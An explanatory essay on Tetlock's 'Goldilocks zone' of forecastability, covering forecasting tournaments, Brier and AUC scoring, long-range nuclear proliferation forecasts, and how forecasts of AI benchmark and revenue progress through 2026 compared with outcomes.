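# Tetlock's Goldilocks zone of forecastability and long-range questions about AI

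## What the Goldilocks zone is and how forecasting skill is measured

The Goldilocks zone of forecastability is the range of question difficulty in which effort and skill improve a forecast. It lies between questions that anyone can answer and questions that no one can. In *Superforecasting* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner advise forecasters to work on questions in that range. Tetlock is at the University of Pennsylvania and has measured the accuracy of political forecasts since the 1980s.

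Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern events years or decades away, such as the arrival of systems that match people at most intellectual work. But most of the evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from questions whose answers were due within about a year. How far that evidence applies to long-range AI forecasts depends on what Tetlock's research tested.

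### The Good Judgment Project

In Tetlock's earlier research, which ran from 1984 to 2004, the average expert did little better than random guessing on many political and economic questions. This result hurt the reputation of expert forecasters, and newspapers repeated it as a joke about a dart-throwing chimpanzee. The research did not establish how good forecasters could become with training and practice.

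In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up a tournament to find out. Five university-based teams had to submit probabilities on the same questions every day from September 2011 to June 2015. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. More than 20,000 volunteers made over a million individual judgments for the project on nearly 500 questions.

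Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, describe the first two years and analyse the 743 people who forecast in both. They were not typical of the public, since entry required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests, almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83 percent were men. The project paid them $150 for the first year and $250 for the second regardless of accuracy, so they competed for places on a leaderboard.

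IARPA chose the questions, so the researchers could not pick ones that would make their forecasters look good. One asked whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012. Another asked whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt within eight weeks. Questions had to be worded precisely to prevent disputes later. For example, a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China meant at least 20 infected people and five casualties. Questions stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 109. Over the whole tournament, the vast majority of forecasts looked more than one month and less than one year ahead. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that, according to a superforecaster, IARPA selected questions for which a reasonable answer would fall between 10 and 90 percent. If so,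 IARPA removed most of the very easy questions before anyone made a forecast.

IARPA hoped a team might beat a control group's average forecast by 20 percent in the first year and 50 percent in the fourth. The Good Judgment Project beat it by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, and IARPA then dropped the other teams.

At the end of each year the project named the most accurate 2 percent of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams with one another. (The name now also covers people picked for top accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting platform.) According to figures that Kokotajlo takes from the book, about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65 across all forecasters. The abstract of *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters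 as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) makes the stronger claim that the group defied the expected regression toward the mean two years in a row. But promotion also meant working with other superforecasters, and teamwork improved accuracy among ordinary forecasters too, so some of the group's sustained accuracy may have come from working together.

A comparison that leaves out the elite teams gives better evidence. After the first 25 questions had closed, Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters and followed both groups through the remaining 174. Each forecaster had tried only about 15 questions by then, yet the groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for two years. A short record on questions of this kind therefore predicts later performance fairly well.

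### The triage advice

The first rule in the book's appendix, *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, is "Triage". Tetlock and Gardner advise forecasters to work on questions in "the Goldilocks zone of difficulty, where effort pays off the most". They recommend skipping "clocklike" questions, where a simple rule of thumb gets close to the right answer, and "cloud-like" questions, where even elaborate statistical models do no better than random guessing.

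The clock stands for the old scientific hope that anyone who knew every force and position in the universe could calculate its future. The cloud stands for systems in which tiny differences grow. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that entering 0.506 instead of 0.506127 in a weather simulation could produce a very different long-term forecast. Most of what people want to predict about politics or business combines features of both.

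A question can move into the Goldilocks zone as its date approaches. The appendix's example of a hopeless question is who will win the 2028 US presidential election, asked twelve years in advance. The authors point out that nobody in 1940 could have named Dwight Eisenhower, then an unknown colonel, as the winner in 1952. In March 2015, the outcome of the 2016 election was still very uncertain, but a forecaster could narrow the field to a few plausible contenders. By December 2026, the 2028 election was less than two years away, about as close as the 2016 election was in that example.

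Other outcomes, such as the appendix's examples of oil prices and currency markets, stay cloud-like at any time horizon. Tetlock's own results are consistent with this. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a recorded seminar, he conceded that the tournament had not shown superforecasters reliably beating large, heavily traded markets (Tetlock, 2015).

The rule is hard to apply because, as Tetlock and Gardner admit, forecasters usually learn how unpredictable something is only after trying to predict it for a while. They name two possible errors, giving up on what one could have predicted and wasting time on what one could not. Weather forecasters know roughly where their limit lies because they check large numbers of forecasts against what happened. Hardly any other field does this, and without such records, a claim that a question lies inside or outside the zone is untested.

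### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome rarely proves a probability wrong. Someone who gives an event a 70 percent chance has not failed if it does not happen. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.75 scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 if the event happens and (0 − 0.75)² = 0.5625 if it does not. The tournament used the original version, which adds up the squared differences for every possible answer and runs from 0 to 2. On a question with two answers, this doubles the simple score, so a forecast of 0.75 scores 0.125 if the event happens. On that scale, spreading probability evenly over all answers would have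 scored 0.53 across the first 199 questions. The average participant scored 0.30.

The average score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 30 percent of the events they give a 30 percent chance occur. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose that 30 out of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 30 percent chance has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and scores 0.21. A second forecaster gives a 60 percent chance to 40 of the events, of which 24 happen, and a 10 percent chance to the other 60, of which 6 happen. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but also distinguishes likelier events from less likely ones, and scores 0.15.

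In general, the average simple Brier score equals the calibration error, minus discrimination, plus a term that depends only on how often the events happened. Here that term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the colleague's discrimination is 0.06. Some studies report calibration error and discrimination separately. Lower scores are better for calibration, and higher scores are better for discrimination. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* explains that in Tetlock's earlier research, a calibration score of .01 means that stated probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 10 percentage points on average, and .04 means they missed by about 20.

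Neither part is much use as a measure of skill unless we know how hard the questions were. Anyone can be perfectly calibrated by giving a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads, or get good Brier scores by predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion. Participants in the tournament could choose which questions to answer, so Mellers and colleagues compared each forecaster with the others on the same question.

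### Why skill shows only in the middle

Suppose that an event has a true chance p and a forecaster says f. The forecaster scores (1 − f)² with probability p and f² with probability 1 − p. The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for misjudging the probability, and it disappears only when f equals p. The Brier score therefore rewards honesty, because forecasters who report a higher or lower probability than they believe can only raise their expected loss.

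Now compare a skilled forecaster with a novice on three questions.

| Question | Best possible forecast | Skilled forecaster | Novice | Unavoidable loss | Novice's extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0196 | 0.0009 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Impenetrable | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The novice's extra loss is a hundred times larger on the middle question than on the easy one. Luck makes the difference even harder to detect. If the questions were independent and all like the middle one, the skilled forecaster's lead would reach twice its standard error after about 30 questions. If they were all like the easy one, it would take about 350. With impenetrable questions it would never happen, because the skilled forecaster has no lead.

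A small difference in Brier scores can still matter in practice, because the score doesn't account for the stakes. An insurer that charges for a 2 percent risk when the true risk is 5 percent will go out of business, and the same difference in the estimated risk of a catastrophe could determine how much a government spends on prevention.

Some forecasters still do worse than others on impenetrable questions. Someone who says 0.9 when nobody can do better than 0.5 loses an extra 0.16 on average, more than the novice loses on the middle question. A calibrated forecaster who admits ignorance will therefore consistently beat an overconfident one. But neither can show discrimination on these questions, because nothing known in advance separates the events that will happen from those that will not.

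Stable differences between forecasters in the tournament do not by themselves prove that the questions lay in the Goldilocks zone, because a habit of overconfidence could produce a stable ranking on hopeless questions too. Other results count against this explanation. Participants were on the correct side of 50 percent on 75 percent of days, against 47 percent for chance, although someone who always bet on the status quo would probably have beaten chance as well. Better evidence comes from a curve that Tetlock showed at the seminar, which isolates discrimination by plotting correct alarms against false ones. Superforecasters caught more of the events that happened for an acceptable number of false alarms. A tutorial of about an hour also improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent over a whole year. Most of IARPA's questions were therefore at least partly predictable, and some people predicted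 them better than others.

### Difficulty and horizon

People often merge two claims from this research. The first is that effort improves forecasts on questions of middling difficulty. The second is that researchers have shown forecasting skill mainly at horizons of about a year or less, where the horizon is the time between a forecast and the date its outcome is known.

Across different kinds of question, how far ahead a forecast looks is a poor guide to its difficulty. Predicting whether the euro will close higher or lower against the dollar tomorrow is close to a coin toss for nearly everyone, while Tetlock and Gardner note that the time of sunrise in Kansas City is predictable fifty years ahead. Within one kind of question, distance usually does add difficulty because small accidents have more time to grow, as in the example of the 2028 election. That may be why readers confuse claims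 about difficulty with claims about distance.

The triage rule is about difficulty and sets no limit in years, but Tetlock has discussed time horizons elsewhere. According to the book's first chapter, the accuracy of experts in the earlier research fell toward chance three to five years out, while superforecasters have measurable skill at three months to a year and a half. In a later session of *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said the IARPA tournament showed the span of time within which selection and training can make a difference, and that at five years hardly anyone does much better than chance or simple extrapolation. In the EA Global *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he said the longest forecasts in the work for IARPA covered 18 to 24 months, and most covered 12 months or less.

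Late in the book, in a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, Tetlock says he sees no evidence that people who forecast politics or the economy can foresee anything a decade ahead except "the excruciatingly obvious" and the occasional lucky hit. The accuracy of experts "declined toward chance five years out". These claims are narrower than their reputation suggests, because they cover only politics and economics, and accuracy that declines toward chance may still be well above it. The ten-year claim also rests on very little data, since only a few ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published the earlier research in 2005. Tetlock also gives a theoretical reason for pessimism. Small disturbances grow over time and limit political forecasts as they limit weather forecasts, but how fast this happens in politics has to be measured.

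Tetlock has since stated the limit more carefully. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (written up in 2022 and 2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues say that the earlier research did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, and that it had no data directly on the question. They also apply the phrase "Goldilocks zone of difficulty" to questions 25 years out, including forecasts of nuclear proliferation. They argue that naming the US president that far ahead would be too hard, and that seeing that Pakistan was a greater proliferation risk than Iceland would be too easy.

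Under the triage rule, forecasters should skip a long-range question if it is cloud-like. If the question merely lies beyond the horizon that researchers have tested, a careful forecast may be worth making, but nobody yet knows how much to trust it. A question well within the tested horizon may also be cloud-like, such as one about an AI system's benchmark score six months from now.

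## How far ahead skill has been found

### Expert Political Judgment

*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes the research Tetlock published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions. A typical question offered three possible futures, such as economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same, and the expert gave a probability for each. The average expert did slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. The experts Tetlock called "foxes" drew on many sources and often said "maybe". They did better than the "hedgehogs", who confidently applied one big idea to everything, but even the foxes beat the simple rule only some of the time.

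The book compares short-term forecasts, which looked one or two years ahead, with long-term ones, which mostly looked three to five years ahead, and finds only a small difference in accuracy. In the figures that Open Philanthropy reproduces, experts' stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points on short-term questions and 16 on long-term ones. The share of the variation in outcomes that experts predicted fell from about 16 percent to 13 percent. Non-experts' calibration was slightly better on the long-term questions.

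The 2015 book's statement that expert accuracy "declined toward chance" is true but easy to misread. Accuracy was already close to chance at one or two years and fell only a little further by five years. The research had almost no results beyond that.

### Why older forecasts do not settle the question

Many long-range forecasts have been published over the past several decades, and the target dates of many have passed. Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy looked to them for lessons about how far Open Philanthropy could trust its own long-range forecasts, and found few.

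Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it's unclear what would have counted. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but researchers found two sources for the true figure that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted people aged 15 and over. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who was 50 percent confident but a terrible one for someone who was 90 percent confident. Usually nobody recorded what a simple rule or an ordinary educated person would have predicted at the time, so we can't tell whether the successes were hard to achieve.

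Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of several hundred such forecasts, but its scoring method was a further problem because it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

At first Muehlhauser could not find any study that scored a large and varied set of forecasts ten or more years ahead and avoided these problems. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy added a pointer to new evidence from Tetlock, whose work it had helped fund.

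### Skeptics and Meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues frame that evidence as a contest between two simplified schools of thought. Radical Skeptics, for whom they cite Nassim Taleb and Mark Blyth, think long-range forecasting of world politics is futile. In their view, disturbances too small for us to measure can push history off course, and nobody can then know whether other forces will pull it back or push it further away. They therefore attribute apparent long-range foresight to luck.

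Moderate Meliorists agree that predictability tends to fall with time, but they expect the rate to vary. Some systems correct themselves after a disturbance and can stay predictable for a long time. How long they stay predictable depends on outside shocks, which forecasters can sometimes anticipate.

The two schools disagree about how often small disturbances grow instead of fading, and the answer may differ by subject. The Skeptics' claim is much stronger, so a single well-documented exception would count against it, and Tetlock and colleagues looked for one.

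### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Alongside the main project, Tetlock asked small groups of people for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. The study covers the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders.

The authors chose these subjects as candidates for the Goldilocks zone because they change slowly and have known causes. They compare their task to that of structural engineers, who cannot say when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the slope and soil type affect the risk. A subject qualified only if between 5 and 25 percent of cases changed over 25 years. The authors left out countries that nobody expected to build nuclear weapons and kept those with a current or abandoned weapons program or an obvious capacity to start one.

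Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988. Four counted as proliferation experts because they said much of their career had involved nuclear weapons. In 1997 there were 34 forecasters, including 11 proliferation experts and 9 experts on borders, who had to have written on their subject. The comparison group consisted of highly educated generalists. None were superforecasters, because that title did not yet exist. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

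For each country, they gave the probability that it would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out at least one verifiable test explosion within the period. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes.

#### How risk adds up over time

These probabilities are cumulative, so they can only rise or stay level as the period gets longer. Suppose that an event has probability f in each period and that the periods are independent. The chance of getting through one period without the event is 1 − f, and the chance of getting through T periods is (1 − f)^T. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

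1 − (1 − f)^T.

A 1 percent annual risk of nuclear war compounds to about 5 percent over 5 years, 22 percent over 25 years and 63.4 percent over a century. A longer horizon can therefore move a question into the Goldilocks zone. If an event is very unlikely in any one year, "no" is an easy answer for next year but a much less safe one for the next 25 years.

Tetlock and colleagues used the formula to check whether people's forecasts were consistent. If the risk stays constant, someone who gives 20 percent for 5 years should give 36 percent for 10 and 67 percent for 25. The forecasts differed from the formula's values by 8 percentage points on average, and most people who started at 10 percent or higher raised their estimates too little for longer periods. The authors say proliferation experts came closest to the formula, but expertise had no significant effect in their regression.

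#### Results

The table gives average Brier scores in the simple form, in which always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25. It includes two tougher baselines: always predicting no change, and always forecasting the rate at which events happened over the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Share of events that happened | Always "no change" | Base rate, known in hindsight | Generalists | Experts |
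|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In forecasts 25 years ahead, proliferation experts had half the error of a rule that knew the base rate in advance. Nearly all of their lead over the generalists came from discrimination, which was twice as high; the two groups were about equally well calibrated. When experts gave a country more than a 50 percent chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, against 45 percent for generalists. This result runs against the authors' suspicion that experts might exaggerate the danger to make their own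 field look important.

In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentaries on the study, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measure discrimination more directly. An official who acted whenever the proliferation experts' five-year forecasts reached a threshold of 30 percent would have caught 82 percent of the events, with false alarms in 4 percent of the cases where nothing happened. A lower threshold catches more events but causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off for every threshold.

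The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination as a single number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast for an event that happened is higher than a randomly chosen forecast for an event that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

On questions about proliferation, experts' forecasts had an AUC of 0.98 at 5 years and 0.97 at 25 years, while generalists' AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On questions about borders, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75 over the same range, and experts had no advantage over generalists.

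Brier scores on borders also got worse 2.5 times as fast as those on proliferation, partly because more borders changed over 25 years than over 5, which raises the part of the score that no forecaster can avoid. The error of the hindsight baseline nearly doubled too. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the events are, so its decline is better evidence that borders became harder to predict.

### How much the study can support

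All the successes on proliferation come from three countries. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Because the researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years, these three countries account for five positive outcomes among the 42 questions at 25 years. At 5 years, the only positive outcome is Pakistan, so the 82 percent above means that nine of the eleven experts gave Pakistan at least a 30 percent chance in 1997. The researchers report a highly significant lead for the experts (p < .001), but their test treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate observations. Many of these concern the same country over overlapping periods, so the true uncertainty is larger.

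High accuracy also means little when events are rare. The political scientist Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, finds it encouraging that forecasters classified over 90 percent of cases correctly. Someone who always predicted no change would have been right about 92 percent of the time on proliferation and 85 percent on borders.

The probability scale was also crude. Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10 percent and were instructed to round down to zero if they felt an event was closer to impossible than to 10 percent. As a result, 65 percent of all judgments were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier scores, but because of it the study cannot show whether anyone can tell a 1 percent risk from a 5 percent risk 25 years ahead.

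Skeptics can also object that the researchers picked answerable questions. Tetlock and colleagues concede this, since the study was meant to give forecasters a fair chance. A more damaging version of the objection is that experts did well only by dismissing countries such as Sweden and Brazil, which any attentive newspaper reader could have done. The researchers reply that experts kept their lead on the hard cases alone. But their narrowest definition of a hard case includes only the three countries that did go nuclear, which makes it a poor test because anyone who gave every country a high probability would pass.

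The average 25-year forecasts for individual countries are more convincing:

| Country | Went nuclear by the study's definition | Experts | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |

Generalists saw almost no difference between Iraq and Pakistan, while experts put them 34 points apart. The experts were therefore discriminating among countries that were all plausible suspects, but the sample was only five countries.

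Looking back in 2022, the authors judged Iran the only country whose nuclear status had at least a moderate chance of turning out differently. If Iran had built a bomb, the experts' lead would have grown slightly, because they had given that outcome a higher probability. The authors also rescored the forecasts for an imaginary arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya followed Iran. Everyone's error rose sharply, and the experts' lead shrank but did not disappear. In their later reply, Tetlock and colleagues say that a chain reaction "in the Arab world and beyond" would quickly have eliminated the lead. Their simulation of four countries doesn't show this, though a wider cascade might have had that effect.

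The study therefore gives Meliorists one good example but leaves Skeptics with plenty of arguments. To stop each side from explaining away unwelcome results, Tetlock and his coauthors want both to place bets before the next study. A Skeptic might expect expertise to have an effect of zero beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a Meliorist might expect 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The effect for proliferation was 0.40 across the three horizons, which is four standard deviations from the Skeptic's guess and about 1.3 from the Meliorist's. The effect for borders was close to zero, as the Skeptic would expect.

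The authors also fit curves to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extend them to a century. On these curves, proliferation experts still beat a constant forecast of 50 percent at 100 years, while forecasts of border changes stop beating it soon after 50 years. Three horizons are too few to support such a projection, and a constant 50 percent is easy to beat when most of the events never happen.

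Data on many more questions exist only for much shorter horizons. Open Philanthropy describes a chart from an unpublished Good Judgment Project report that shows AUC by the number of days before a question closed. At about 375 days, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, but superforecasters did substantially better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser notes that this would be consistent with a slow decline in accuracy at longer horizons but cannot establish one. There is probably little data near 375 days, since most of the tournament's questions closed much sooner.

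The two sets of results show that the time horizon alone is a poor guide to forecasting skill. Ordinary forecasters in the tournament had no measurable discrimination a year ahead, yet the generalists in the older study scored 0.75 on borders and 0.89 on proliferation 25 years ahead. The forecasters differed between the studies, but the questions differed even more. IARPA wanted uncertain questions about fast-moving events, while Tetlock's older questions were about things that rarely change.

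### Causal regularity

In a commentary on the study, *What is predictable?*, Treisman (2024) proposes that the limit depends not on time alone but on "causal regularity", meaning how consistently the same causes lead to the same outcome. Expertise should help most when regularity is moderate, because non-experts also get the answer right when causes are very regular, and nobody does when every case is different. This is close to the Goldilocks zone, but it gives a reason why a question falls inside or outside it.

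A country's move toward democracy can be easier to forecast over 10 to 20 years than over the next year. Treisman found in *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason* that economic development goes with more democratic government, but only over that longer period. In the short run, faster growth helps the current leader stay in power, and higher income usually leads to a democratic breakthrough only after that leader has fallen.

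The same idea could explain why expertise helped with proliferation but not with borders. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and specialists can keep track of them. Borders change for many reasons, and few people know the politics of both Quebec and Kurdistan. Poast adds that nuclear programs are so technical that a well-informed outsider can misread the news about them and underestimate how hard a bomb is to build. The political scientist Etel Solingen suggests that generalists relied too much on the theory that threatened states will seek their own nuclear weapons if they can. The forecasts fit her explanation fairly well. Generalists gave Saudi Arabia a 14 percent chance and Taiwan 7 percent, while experts gave them 6 and 1 percent.

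Tetlock and colleagues welcome the proposal and read the AUC results as support for it. But they calculated those results after the outcomes were known, and two subjects are not enough to test a general theory. A fair test would require rating the regularity of many subjects before anyone scored the forecasts. Otherwise, subjects may be called regular just because experts turned out to predict them well.

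The authors suggest an experiment for a new tournament running from 2024 to 2049. Researchers would give non-experts a short checklist of questions, such as whether a country has the means to build a bomb and whether its leaders think the benefits outweigh the sanctions. If Treisman is right, the checklist should bring non-experts closer to the specialists on proliferation and help much less on borders.

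## Forecasts of AI progress and of the arrival of AGI

AI changes much faster than nuclear arsenals and borders, so questions about it may be too hard to forecast even when the answers are due within a year or two. Early results from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put AI questions near the hard end of the Goldilocks zone. According to an analysis on Open Philanthropy's website, forecasts on AI questions there were significantly better than chance but less accurate than the site's average. Forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems.

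### Short-range forecasts in the XPT

More detailed evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were about half superforecasters and half domain experts. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in four stages, with incentives for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

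Some questions looked ahead to 2100, but 38 of the 172 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
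| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. One reason may be that experts were further off on green technology, though both groups were too optimistic about it. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate.

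Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about slow trends, which continued. Such questions are close to the clocklike end of Tetlock and Gardner's scale. "No change" was a bad forecast for the AI benchmarks, however, because scores were rising fast.

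The median of many forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. But the medians showed only weak signs of beating a forecast of "no change", and no signs of beating a forecast that the trend would continue.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, checks some of its forecasts against events. He reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that AI experts did somewhat better.

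FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd expected the best AI score to reach 32 percent by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists expected. The best score was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

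Another question used the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a LEAP survey that opened on April 20, when the record at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

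Todd's method is more likely to identify forecasts that were too low than ones that were too high. A score can exceed a forecast months before the deadline, but a forecast that is too high cannot be proven wrong until then. Todd wrote in October about forecasts for the end of December, and suspects that one of them, a personal median of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies, will prove too high. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic growth or employment by then.

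The shortest-range miss was in mathematics. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) recounts that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that on September 8 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A single miss at 5 percent proves little, but hardly anyone else had expected it either. According to Todd, a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for an achievement of this kind.

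Another group did much better over a single year. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers for forecasts for the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Most reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed their median forecasts:

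| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

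Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, these ranges contained the answer about 81 percent of the time on average, which is almost perfect calibration. For revenue, they contained it only 58 percent of the time.

The FrontierMath result was partly lucky. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the top FrontierMath score jumped from 2 percent to about 25. People who answered before the announcement guessed much too low, and those who answered afterward guessed somewhat too high, so their errors partly canceled out. Still, the typical respondent expected a top score of 40 percent by the end of 2025, while most LEAP panelists, answering months later, expected less than 32 percent by the end of 2026. The panel therefore had access to the information it needed for a better forecast.

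### Why the forecasts missed

Todd attributes many of the errors to a change in the growth rate. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. A midpoint forecast is reasonable when either trend could hold, but it will be wrong whichever one does, so such errors reflect the difficulty of the question more than a lack of skill.

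Todd also admits that he misread the shape of benchmark curves, which was an avoidable mistake. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes about as long to go from 2 to 4 percent as from 10 to 20 percent. Growth has to slow near 100 percent, so a common model is an S-shaped curve on which the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), grow by a constant factor each year.

On FrontierMath, the rise from 2 percent to 40.7 percent in 2025 multiplied the odds by about 34. Multiplying them by the same factor in 2026, as an S-curve implies, would take the score to 96 percent, while adding the same number of percentage points would take it to only 79. The actual score of 94 percent in September fits the S-curve well. But the projection depends heavily on the starting score. Starting from o3's 24 percent, which OpenAI measured itself at the end of 2024, the same formula gives only 60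 percent for the end of 2026.

Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts. It found that some had ignored the existing trend and argued that the test looked hard, while others thought companies would avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores because of the scrutiny they would attract. When forecasting revenue, many respondents did extrapolate, assuming growth of two to three times a year. Even from an accurate starting figure, that would have given at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times, so the past trend could not have produced the right answer.

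Extrapolating trends has also worked over longer periods. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that most of its technical predictions held up, including those about chatbots becoming agents and the amount of computing used for the largest training run of 2024. Most of its political and cultural predictions failed, including those of a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. Nardo adds that politics and economics now have more influence on the course of AI, and that nobody can forecast them by extrapolating a trend. Kokotajlo's record is weak evidence of how well other people could forecast five years ahead, since he is only one forecaster and his account attracted attention because so much of it came true.

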